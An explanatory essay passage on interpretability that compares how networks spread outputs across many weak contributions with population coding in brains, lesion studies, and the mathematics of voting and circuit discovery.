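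They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They added neurons to some layers and routed selected words in the forest stories to those neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly retrained the model on the other stories to repair the damage. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed the topic better than leaving the labelled stories out of training.

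Routing can work with incomplete labels because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In another experiment, they routed the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that entry, although the researchers had not routed them. A plausible reason is that once a region is useful for a topic, further training on related text strengthens it instead of building a second copy elsewhere.

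Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version with researchers at Anthropic, called selective gradient masking. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted topic and divides the training data into three groups:

- Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved parts.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved parts switched off, so the rest learns to work without them.
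- Unlabelled text updates everything.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parts to zero. The unwanted knowledge may still be spread over many weak neurons within those parts, but nobody has to identify which neuron does what, because the first two rules are designed to make the reserved parts removable as a group.

They first used the method to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model, reserving one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons per layer for Spanish. Whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabelled, masking removed the language more thoroughly than filtering out the labelled text, although the model became somewhat worse at English. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

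They then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, masking left the model knowing less biology than filtering did, even when the filter also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Reaching the same level of general knowledge took about 6% more computation.

The researchers tested whether the knowledge was really gone by retraining the models on biology and measuring how much text the models needed to recover their original performance.

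| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to recover it (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU, which disrupts a finished model's representations of the topic | 13 |
| Filtering out biology | 85 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 |

The model treated with RMU recovered about seven times as fast as the masked one, which suggests that it had kept much of its knowledge of biology. The masked model needed as much text as one trained without the articles labelled as biology or related subjects.

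Confinement has to happen during training, so it can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Developers must choose the topics in advance and label at least some of the relevant text. The largest model in either project had about 700 million parameters, and it is not yet known whether leakage keeps falling in models hundreds of times larger.

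## Population codes and degeneracy in nervous systems

Unlike developers, who can decide before training where an artificial network will store some of its knowledge, neuroscientists study systems they did not design. They faced the problem of many weak contributors long before researchers began ablating attention heads.

### Arm movements as a sum of votes

Working with Schwartz and Kettner, Georgopoulos (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, recorded single neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys as they reached for lit buttons in eight directions. Each directional neuron fired fastest for one preferred direction, but its firing rate also changed for most of the others. For 224 of the 282 neurons, the rate fitted a simple rule:

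rate = b + k cos θ

Here b is the neuron's baseline rate, k is the strength of its tuning, and θ is the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction. None of the neurons responded to only one or two neighbouring directions, so no single neuron indicated precisely where the arm was going.

The researchers therefore combined the neurons into a population vector. Each neuron contributed an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to its rate minus b, so the arrow pointed the opposite way when the rate was below b. The sum of the arrows pointed very close to the direction of the movement.

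As a toy example, suppose that 400 neurons control movements in a plane, with b = 20 and k = 10. The neurons fall into four groups of 100, each preferring a different direction, and the arm moves in a direction 30 degrees above rightward.

| Preferred direction | Rate | Change from baseline | Arrow from each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28.7 | +8.7 | 8.7 right |
| Up | 25.0 | +5.0 | 5.0 up |
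| Left | 11.3 | −8.7 | 8.7 right |
| Down | 15.0 | −5.0 | 5.0 up |

The arrows add up to 1,732 right and 1,000 up, an angle of 30 degrees. A winner-take-all rule, which follows only the most active neurons, would send the arm straight to the right. Removing one neuron that prefers rightward movements turns the total by about 0.1 degrees. If the target extends 10 degrees to either side, the arm still hits it even if any 62 of the 200 neurons that prefer right or left are removed. Each neuron is therefore a but-for cause of the arm's exact direction but not of its hitting the target.

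Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, called these contributions "votes" and applied the method to 475 neurons. The population vector was on average 14.6 degrees away from the direction of movement. They proved that the two would match exactly if each neuron's tuning is symmetric around its preferred direction, the preferred directions are spread evenly through space, and b and k do not depend on the preferred direction. These conditions explain why the sum points the right way without listing any of the 475 neurons.

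When Georgopoulos and colleagues recalculated the vector from random samples of neurons, its direction became only slightly more consistent beyond about 150 neurons. They described the vector as "relatively immune to cell loss", though they had removed neurons only from the calculation, not from the monkeys' brains. The result shows that a researcher can predict a movement from a fraction of the neurons, but not that a monkey could make the movement with a fraction of them. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that a unit's activity can be a poor guide to its contribution, because other parts of the network transform its signal.

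### Silencing part of an eye-movement map

Experimenters have intervened more directly in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps produce saccades, the rapid eye movements that shift our gaze. The colliculus is organised as a map, in which the location of the active neurons specifies the direction and size of the saccade. A large population of neurons is active before each saccade, including many that favour a slightly different saccade.

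The brain could follow the most active neurons, add up all the contributions or take their average, weighted by activity. Silencing some of the neurons can distinguish these rules. Suppose three groups favour saccades of 8, 10 and 12 degrees in the same direction, and their activities are 1, 2 and 1. To add up the contributions, we multiply each group's activity by its preferred size, sum the results and divide by 4, the total activity before silencing. To average them, we divide the same sum by the activity that remains after silencing.

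| Group silenced | Most active group | Sum | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10° | 10° | 10° |
| 8° | 10° | 8° | 10.7° |
| 10° | 8° or 12° | 5° | 10° |
| 12° | 10° | 7° | 9.3° |

In the late 1980s, experimenters used lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, to temporarily silence a small part of the active population. The saccades shifted as expected from a weighted average of the remaining neurons. This counts against a winner-take-all rule, under which the less active neurons would make no difference.

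When the brain averages activity across groups of neurons, ranking the groups by the effect of removing each one can be misleading. In the example, silencing the 10-degree group leaves the saccade unchanged, although this group supplies half the activity, while silencing either of the weaker groups shifts it. The largest contributor appears to have no effect because removing it also reduces the total by which the brain divides. The final normalising step in a transformer can mislead circuit searches for a similar reason.

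Kasap and van Opstal (2018), in *Double Stimulation in a Spiking Neural Network Model*, point out that stimulating two sites in the colliculus at once produces roughly a weighted average of the two saccades, whereas recordings from single neurons suggest that the effects of all their electrical impulses add up. These findings are compatible if other connections hold the total activity roughly constant, because a sum then behaves like an average. But a simple sum doesn't fully explain how saccades depend on the strength of stimulation. Alizadeh and Van Opstal (2022), in *A spiking neural network model of the Superior Colliculus*, note that saccades hardly change when strong stimulation becomes stronger, but become smaller and slower when stimulation is weak. An earlier model based on linear summation did not reproduce this.

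### How few neurons can a mouse detect?

Silencing neurons tests whether they are necessary. To test how many are sufficient, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (*How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, 2020) used light to activate small groups of neurons in the part of the mouse cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They then checked whether the mouse's behaviour showed that it had noticed.

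Mice could detect the activation of about 14 neurons. Detection rose steeply as the researchers activated more, and levelled off at about 37. This resembles an election with a threshold. If any 14 of a given 37 neurons were enough, about six billion different groups of 14 would be sufficient, and "at least 14 were active" would explain detection better than a list of the active neurons.

However, the threshold isn't a fixed property of those neurons. Dalgleish and colleagues found that the curve could shift with learning, and that activating one group inhibited its neighbours. *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state and sensory context* (2024) found that the effect of activating neurons also varies with the animal's condition and what it is sensing. The Dalgleish experiment also doesn't show that mice normally rely on so few neurons to feel something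 with their whiskers, because it tests only sufficiency.

### Twenty million versions of one rhythm

A small group of neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters shows a different kind of surplus. It produces a repeating pattern of activity called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated a simplified circuit with three neurons and seven connections. They ran all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each connection.

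The neurons fired in the right order in 20% of the circuits. Prinz and colleagues then set a stricter test, using recordings from 99 lobsters to define acceptable ranges for 15 features, such as the length of each burst of activity. The test left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. In these, six of the seven connections could have any strength from zero to the maximum tested, while the seventh was almost always weak. Even among circuits that matched a chosen example to within 10% on all 15 features, most connections varied over the full range.

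Each of these circuits needs all three of its neurons, because they have to fire in turn to produce the rhythm. The circuits are therefore not redundant in the way that the eleven components behind "Rome" are. Many different circuits could produce the rhythm, but an individual animal has only one of them.

Suppose a circuit produces a rhythm only if the product of two of its settings is between 9 and 11. The pairs (1, 10), (2, 5) and (10, 1) all work, but halving either number in any pair stops the rhythm. Each setting is therefore a but-for cause in its own circuit, although no particular value is necessary in general. Averaging the first and last pairs gives (5.5, 5.5), whose product is about 30, so a description of the average animal could describe a circuit that doesn't work. Similarly, finding that several trained networks solve a task with different circuits doesn't show that any of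 the networks contains a backup.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. Such a database can show which settings would work, but not which ones animals have. But Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the same neuron's electrical properties varied severalfold between animals. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (2023), a short review, reports that recordings have confirmed similar rhythms in animals with structural differences.

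Newer simulations also support the main finding. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports that among circuits with closely matched timing, seven of the 15 settings spanned more than 94% of their permitted range. But not every setting is equally free to vary. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) reports that the rhythm withstands changes to the connections better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties.

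### Copies and substitutes

Biologists call this property degeneracy, meaning that different structures can produce the same result. In a 2001 review, Edelman and Gally distinguished it from redundancy, which means having several copies of the same structure. A hospital with two identical diesel generators has redundancy, while one with a diesel generator and a battery has degeneracy. Both can cope with a broken generator, but only the second can cope with a fuel shortage.

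Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed measures of both properties in 1999. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, explain how they work. An experimenter adds a little noise to a group of elements, A, and measures the mutual information between the group and the system's output, which is how much the group's activity reveals about the output. Call this I(A). Then

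redundancy = Σ I(each element) − I(all elements)

degeneracy = ½ × Σₖ average of [I(A) + I(the rest) − I(all elements)]

The average covers every group A of k elements, and the sum covers every group size. If A and the remaining elements affect the output in entirely separate ways, their information adds up to the total and the bracketed term is zero. The term is positive when their information overlaps.

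The table applies the formulas to three invented systems, each with four elements.

| System | I for one element | I for two | I for three | I for four | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Identical copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Different but overlapping | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The copies have the highest redundancy because three of the four add nothing. The overlapping elements have the highest degeneracy. No two are copies, but any two provide all the information, so the system can lose the other two.

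The degeneracy measure is hard to use on large systems, because there are more than 10³⁰ ways to divide a network of 100 elements in two. Albert and colleagues also object that the redundancy measure doesn't identify which elements are redundant, so it can't be used to list causes.

Inactive parts can also distort the result. In *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022) cut connections in networks of ten on/off nodes, and degeneracy appeared to rise. They suspected that the cuts had isolated some nodes, whose activity then never changed. When they made every node occasionally flip at random, cutting connections lowered degeneracy, as expected.

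### Why single lesions mislead

Neurologists have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do after damage to it. This inference applies the but-for test to the brain, and it fails when another region can do the same job. *Lost in translation* suggests that researchers look for necessary and sufficient links in a short chain because a causal model with a thousand parameters would be too complicated to understand. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* (2021) advises caution about claims of necessity or sufficiency when an experiment has disturbed only one part of a network.

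A second lesion can reverse the effect of the first. This is known as the Sprague effect, from experiments on cat vision in the 1960s. One explanation is that two regions inhibit each other, so damage to one leaves the other too strong until it is damaged as well, which restores the balance.

*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005) describes a method that Keinan and colleagues introduced in 2004. The method uses many combinations of lesions to calculate each part's Shapley value, with the system's performance as the payoff. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (2025) applies it to stroke patients, with 150 brain areas as the players. But researchers can't choose where a stroke occurs, and strokes often damage neighbouring areas together, so the data will lack many of the combinations they need.

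### A lesion study of nineteen neurons

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) avoided that problem by using a network they could damage in any way they liked. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections and played the arcade game Space Invaders, scoring 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. The researchers first cut each neuron and connection separately, then estimated Shapley values from about 70,000 combinations of cuts.

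Cutting one inhibitory connection, from neuron 0 back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection or silencing any neuron. But silencing neuron 0, which cut all 11 of its connections, including that one, did no harm.

Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. Another neuron excites it, and the inhibitory loop normally keeps neuron 0 from taking over. The table shows, in simplified form, what happens when the loop and the exciting input are cut.

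| Inhibitory loop | Exciting input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Plays |
| Cut | Intact | Freezes |
| Intact | Cut | Plays |
| Cut | Cut | Plays |

If playing counts as 1 and freezing as 0, cutting the loop alone lowers the score by 1 and cutting the input alone leaves it unchanged. The Shapley values in this small example are +½ for the loop and −½ for the input, and the negative value reflects the harm that the input can do. In the full network, Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a positive value for the loop and a negative one for the input, and ranked neuron 0 as the most important.

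Single cuts and Shapley values measure different things, though the researchers regard the single cuts as biased and the Shapley values as more accurate. Cutting neuron 0 alone is the right test of whether the intact network needs it, and the result shows that it doesn't. The Shapley value also reflects what neuron 0 does in networks with many other parts missing. Its high rank is useful mainly because it led the researchers to the loop and the input. They could explain the freezing only after they examined the neurons' activity.

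The researchers kept this network's weights fixed, so no part of it learned to compensate, and the reversal came entirely from the existing connections. GPT-2 behaves similarly on the indirect-object task, where ablating every attention head does less damage than ablating only the circuit for names.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also describe a study in which Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and recorded which games would still start. Some transistors seemed necessary for a particular game. Jonas and Kording called it "grossly misleading" to conclude that these transistors were specialised for that game, because each transistor performs a simple operation that is not specific to any one game. Testing every combination of transistors would not correct this mistake by itself, since a transistor could have a high Shapley value for a game without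 being specialised for it.

### How far the comparison goes

The arithmetic of sums, averages and thresholds is the same for neurons in a brain and components in a network, but researchers can't test it equally well in both.

A brain's output varies even when its input is the same, whereas an artificial network's output doesn't, apart from tiny rounding differences or deliberate randomness. Georgopoulos and colleagues estimated how much the population vector's direction would vary if they sampled different neurons, and found a 95% range of 6.2 degrees on either side. Variation in the same neurons from one trial to the next gave 8.4 degrees, and both sources together gave 10.6. A single neuron's contribution, which was about 0.1 degrees in the toy example, would be very hard to detect amid that variation. Even with an artificial network, Fakhar and Hilgetag needed thousands of games for each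 single cut, because the game varied.

Researchers also have less access to a brain than to a transformer. They record only a small sample of the brain's neurons, and a drug such as lidocaine silences whatever cells it reaches. The direction of influence is also harder to establish, because connections in a brain often run in both directions, while a transformer's layers run in a fixed order.

Finally, a brain can reorganise after an injury. If a patient recovers a lost ability over several months, another region may have been able to do the job all along, or may have learned it since. An artificial network's weights stay fixed during a single run, so any compensation that appears immediately after an ablation must come from connections that were already there. This inference no longer holds if researchers resume training, because the model may then relearn the ability.

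## How short can an explanation of a vote be?

Brains and artificial networks have far too many neurons to list, but there are other ways to explain a result. In the 11–0 election, "at least six people voted for Mr. B" explained his victory without naming any voters. A short explanation could be a list of a few causes that were each necessary, a small set of causes that was enough to secure the result, or a short rule that gives the result for any combination of contributions. An output can have one of these kinds of explanation without the others.

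### A list, a set and a rule

Suppose 101 people all vote for Mr. B, who needs 51 votes to win. No single vote was necessary, and under Halpern's modified definition of causation, every set of 51 voters is a minimal cause. One line is enough to describe these sets, but there are about 2 × 10²⁹ of them, and a computer that listed a billion every second would need about six trillion years to finish.

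| Case | Necessary contributions | Smallest sufficient set | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101–0 vote | None | 51 | At least 51 of 101 |
| 51–50 vote | 51 | 51 | At least 51 of 101 |
| Unanimous jury | 12 | 12 | All 12 |
| Ten live bullets | None | 1 | At least one |

A vote can have a short explanation even when the voting rule is long. Suppose a committee has a chair and 20 other members. A motion passes if the chair votes yes. Otherwise, the members look up the result in a book with an entry for each of the 1,048,576 ways the other 20 can vote, and the entries follow no pattern. When the chair votes yes, that vote alone is a sufficient set, but stating the whole rule requires reproducing the book.

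Majority rule can be stated briefly partly because all votes count equally. If each of 101 voters had a different weight, the rule would have to include 101 weights. A phrase like "registered voters" also keeps the rule short by picking out the whole electorate. An explanation that cites "at least six of these eleven components" still has to list all eleven, unless they share a property that researchers can name. Grouped variables and better units are useful because they can replace such a list with a short description.

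A prediction often has several minimal causes. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents a program that finds all of them for small networks, using the modified definition. The causes are facts about the input, such as a loan applicant's income. Strobel and colleagues found more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of their tests, and they argue that reporting only one can hide other, independent reasons. Their program handled models with up to 28 variables in three minutes or less. For 101 unanimous voters, the full list would be too long for any program to print.

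### Predicting the winner from some of the votes

A set of votes that is too small to secure a result may still be good evidence of it. Mossel (2009), in *Gaussian bounds for noise correlation of functions*, considers an election in which each person is equally likely to vote either way, and an observer sees each vote with probability ρ. In a large electorate with majority rule, the observer's best guess is right with probability

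accuracy = ½ × [1 + (2/π) × arcsin √ρ]

A guess based on half of the votes is right 75% of the time. The seen and unseen halves can be treated as producing independent leads of about the same typical size. The guess is wrong only if the unseen half favours the other candidate and has the larger lead. Each of these has a probability of ½, so the guess is wrong with a probability of ¼.

| Share of votes seen | Accuracy under majority rule | Accuracy if one voter decides everything |
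|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 55% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 97% | 99.5% |

Changing the voting rule would not help much. Mossel proves that if a rule favours neither candidate and gives every voter little influence, its results are at most slightly more predictable than those of majority rule in a large electorate.

Landslides are much easier to predict. Suppose a million people each vote for Mr. B with probability 0.6, independently of one another. He almost certainly wins, with about 600,000 votes. In a random sample of 11 voters, he has a majority 75% of the time, so these 11 votes are as informative as half of all the votes in the evenly split election. A sample of 101 gives the right winner about 98% of the time. If p is the probability that each person votes for the leading candidate, 98% accuracy requires a sample of about

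n = 4.2 × p(1 − p)/(p − ½)²

At p = 0.51, that is about 10,500 people. The size of the electorate makes little difference, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

About 100,000 of Mr. B's supporters would have to switch to reverse the landslide, so removing a small set of votes would not change the result. A set of votes that guaranteed his victory would need about 500,000 members. In an electorate ten times as large, both numbers would be ten times as large, but a sample of 101 would still be enough to predict the winner.

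The sample is informative because it resembles the rest of the electorate, not because it determines the result. Someone who already knew that each voter favoured Mr. B with probability 0.6 could predict his victory without seeing any votes. Predictions from the sample are less reliable if the votes aren't independent. For example, the votes of 101 neighbours who influence one another may reveal little about how people vote elsewhere.

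### A fixed quota and the sign of a sum

Under majority rule, the result is the sign of a sum. If a vote for Mr. B counts as +1 and a vote against him as −1, he wins when the total is positive. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a more general form:

result = sign of (a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)

Here xᵢ is the vote of person i, aᵢ is its weight and a₀ is a constant. With 101 equal votes and a₀ = 0, Mr. B needs 51 votes. If a₀ = −20, he needs 61.

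How easily a sample predicts the result depends on how far support is from the quota, not on how far it is from one half. Suppose Mr. B now needs 60% of the vote and each person supports him with probability 0.6. The result is close to a coin toss, and a sample of 101 is almost useless for predicting it, although the votes are as lopsided as before.

A similar problem arises when researchers switch off part of a network. In the eleven-component example, "Rome" needs six working components only because the bias stays in place. Without the bias, any one component would be enough. If researchers kept 10 components out of 100 and the answer changed, those 10 might still be representative, but their total could be too small to outweigh a constant that all 100 could outweigh. Multiplying the 10 contributions by ten would correct for this.

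### When a short list must exist

In 1998, the mathematician Ehud Friedgut proved that some yes-or-no rules must depend almost entirely on a few variables. A function that depends on only a few variables is called a junta. Friedgut's theorem uses each voter's Banzhaf index, which mathematicians call the voter's influence. The sum of these influences, K, is the average number of pivotal voters, as *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024) explains. According to the version of the theorem in *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026), there is always a junta that matches the rule to within an error of ε and depends on at most

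2^(C × K/ε)

voters, where C is a constant. The size of the electorate doesn't appear in this formula either.

Friedgut's theorem doesn't guarantee a short list of voters for majority rule, because the rule's total influence grows with the electorate. O'Donnell shows that this influence is about √(2n/π) for n voters, or about 800 for a million. The theorem's limit on the list's length is then larger than the electorate. Mossel's formula implies that no short list exists, since a list would have to include about 90% of the voters to match the majority's decision 90% of the time. Among rules under which extra votes never hurt a candidate, majority rule has the largest total influence, so Friedgut's theorem is least useful for it.

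The list can be long even when total influence is low. Under a rule called "tribes", the voters belong to separate groups, and a motion passes if at least one group votes for it unanimously. Total influence grows only with the logarithm of the number of voters, n, but a good approximation must still use a number of votes roughly proportional to n/log n.

The theorem also assumes that yes and no votes are about equally common, and *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (2026) points out that it fails when they are not. Suppose 1,000 people each vote yes with probability 0.001, and a single yes is enough to pass a motion. The motion passes about 63% of the time. Redrawing one person's vote at random rarely changes the result, and the chances of a change add up to only about 0.7 over all 1,000 people. Yet no short list of voters predicts the result. Transcoder features may be more like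 these voters than like coin tosses, because each is inactive on most tokens.

Weak contributions can be easy to summarise even when no short list of them exists. A recurring theme of O'Donnell's lectures is that every yes-or-no function has a "junta part", which comes from a few influential variables, and a "Gaussian part", which comes from many weak ones. If the weak contributions are independent, their sum roughly follows a bell curve, so its average and spread are enough to describe it. By the Berry–Esséen theorem, if the sum is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the error in this description is at most roughly the standard deviation of the largest single contribution. The bell curve is therefore most accurate when every contribution is weak, which is also when a list is least useful. In a network, however, later components respond to earlier ones, so their contributions may not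 be independent.

### Finding a small circuit

A small sufficient set may exist and still be hard to find, though weighted voting alone doesn't make it hard. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied perceptrons, networks that only take a weighted vote of their inputs. Fast methods exist for finding both the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a perceptron's output and the smallest change that reverses it. To find the set, one takes the inputs that support the output most strongly until the rest can't reverse it. In networks with hidden layers, finding the smallest change is NP-complete, which means a proposed answer is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Finding the smallest set that guarantees the output is harder still.

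In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about neurons instead of inputs. They studied MLPs without the rest of a transformer.

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the right output on one input | NP-complete |
| Find one that gives the right output on every input | Believed to be harder than NP-complete |
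| Find a removal of limited size that changes the output on one input | NP-complete |
| Find a blocking set of limited size | At least as hard as NP-complete |
| Check that an output survives every removal of up to k neurons from a chosen group | coNP-complete, but manageable if the group is small |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit for one input | Fast |

For a coNP-complete task, a counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples in every case. The six neurons that shape the word after "an" are manageable because they have only 64 combinations.

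The difficulty remains even when the search is limited to shallow networks or small circuits, or when it only has to find a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

A researcher can easily find a quasi-minimal circuit by switching off neurons one after another until the output changes. The neurons that were on just before the change reproduce the output, and removing the next one breaks it. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think existing searches are well equipped to find this kind of circuit. This would explain why the circuits these searches find often include unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

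These are worst-case results. If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, no fast method works for every network, but a particular trained network could still be easy to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce helpful structure, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also leave open whether accepting small errors in the output would make the search easier.

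A circuit can be hard to find even if it is small. A network could have a ten-neuron circuit that would take centuries to discover. In the 101–0 vote, a smallest sufficient set is large but easy to find, because any 51 people will do.

Researchers can also search for causes without trying to find them all. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) reports that identifying actual causes is NP-complete. The paper's method is faster because it explores only the most promising combinations, so it can miss some causes.

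Knowing a system's structure can make it much easier to prove that an input is unnecessary. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, shows that this problem is coNP-complete in general but can be quick to solve given a suitable decomposition or a proof of symmetry. In an election with 101 voters, any two voters are interchangeable, so we can check the rule "at least 51" on 102 possible totals instead of 2.5 × 10³⁰ combinations of votes. Simas also studied a digit classifier that reads an image as 16 blocks. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its predictions on 510 test inputs, but preserving them on all four billion possible inputs took 15. Because the classifier was a decision tree, Simas could use its structure to check every possible input without running them all.

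### A short rule without a short proof

A rule can describe a network accurately even if nobody can write a short proof that it does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head, which gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copied what it attended to. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

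The researchers then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each model. They could either run all 16.8 million possible inputs or use what they knew about the mechanism to reduce the computation.

| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 95.3% | 3.4 × 10⁷ |
| Also use the details of how each works | 70.2% | 2 × 10⁶ |

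Understanding the mechanism made the short proofs' guarantees much stronger. For example, the proof that guaranteed 70.2% used the fact that some parts of the calculation barely vary. Without that fact, a proof of about the same length guaranteed only 34.9%.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the result is very simple, with one pattern about 620 times as strong as the next. But simplifying each matrix separately left small errors with no recognisable pattern. The researchers couldn't explain why these errors didn't build up, so the proof had to allow for the worst possible combination. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

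Suppose the main mechanism gives the right answer a margin of 5, and 10,000 leftover contributions each add or subtract 0.01. If their signs are random and independent, they typically shift the margin by about 1 in either direction, which is too little to change the answer. If they all subtract, they reduce the margin by 100. The contributions may mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof must allow for the worst case until someone shows that it can't happen.

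Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. They suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about typical behavior rather than the worst case. Their models had only one layer and no MLPs, so errors could have more chances to build up in larger networks.

### Can anyone compress a large model?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against short mechanistic explanations in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think it unlikely that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. If someone could, a far simpler model might be able to replace it. They add that compression loses unusual cases, where the risks often are.

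The argument about size is strong for explaining a whole model, but much weaker for explaining one output. The number of votes for Mr. B explains why he won, even though explaining why a million people voted as they did would take many books. Similarly, a group of "Texas" features can help explain why a model answered "Austin" without explaining everything else the model has learned.

The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer. Rough summaries are less reliable when the vote is close. If a short rule omits contributions that typically add up to 1, it will be reliable when the margin is 5 but not when it is 0.5. Its average accuracy could still be high if most test inputs had large margins.

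Other researchers are more optimistic. Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the field's successes are increasing quickly. Many of these successes depend on well-chosen variables, such as groups of features or units that match the network's own calculations.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also want explanations in terms of better variables. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule, and recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons. Mechanistic researchers identify small parts and then combine them, while Hendrycks and Hiscott would start with the overall pattern. Their approach avoids a search through billions of parts, but a pattern could predict an output without helping to produce it, as an opinion poll predicts an election. Researchers would still have to change the pattern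 and see whether the output changed as expected.

Researchers could make a short rule safer to use, however they find it, by also estimating the margin and the likely size of the contributions the rule omits. If the margin is much larger, the omitted contributions probably don't matter. If the two are similar, researchers would have to examine the omitted contributions before trusting the rule's prediction.
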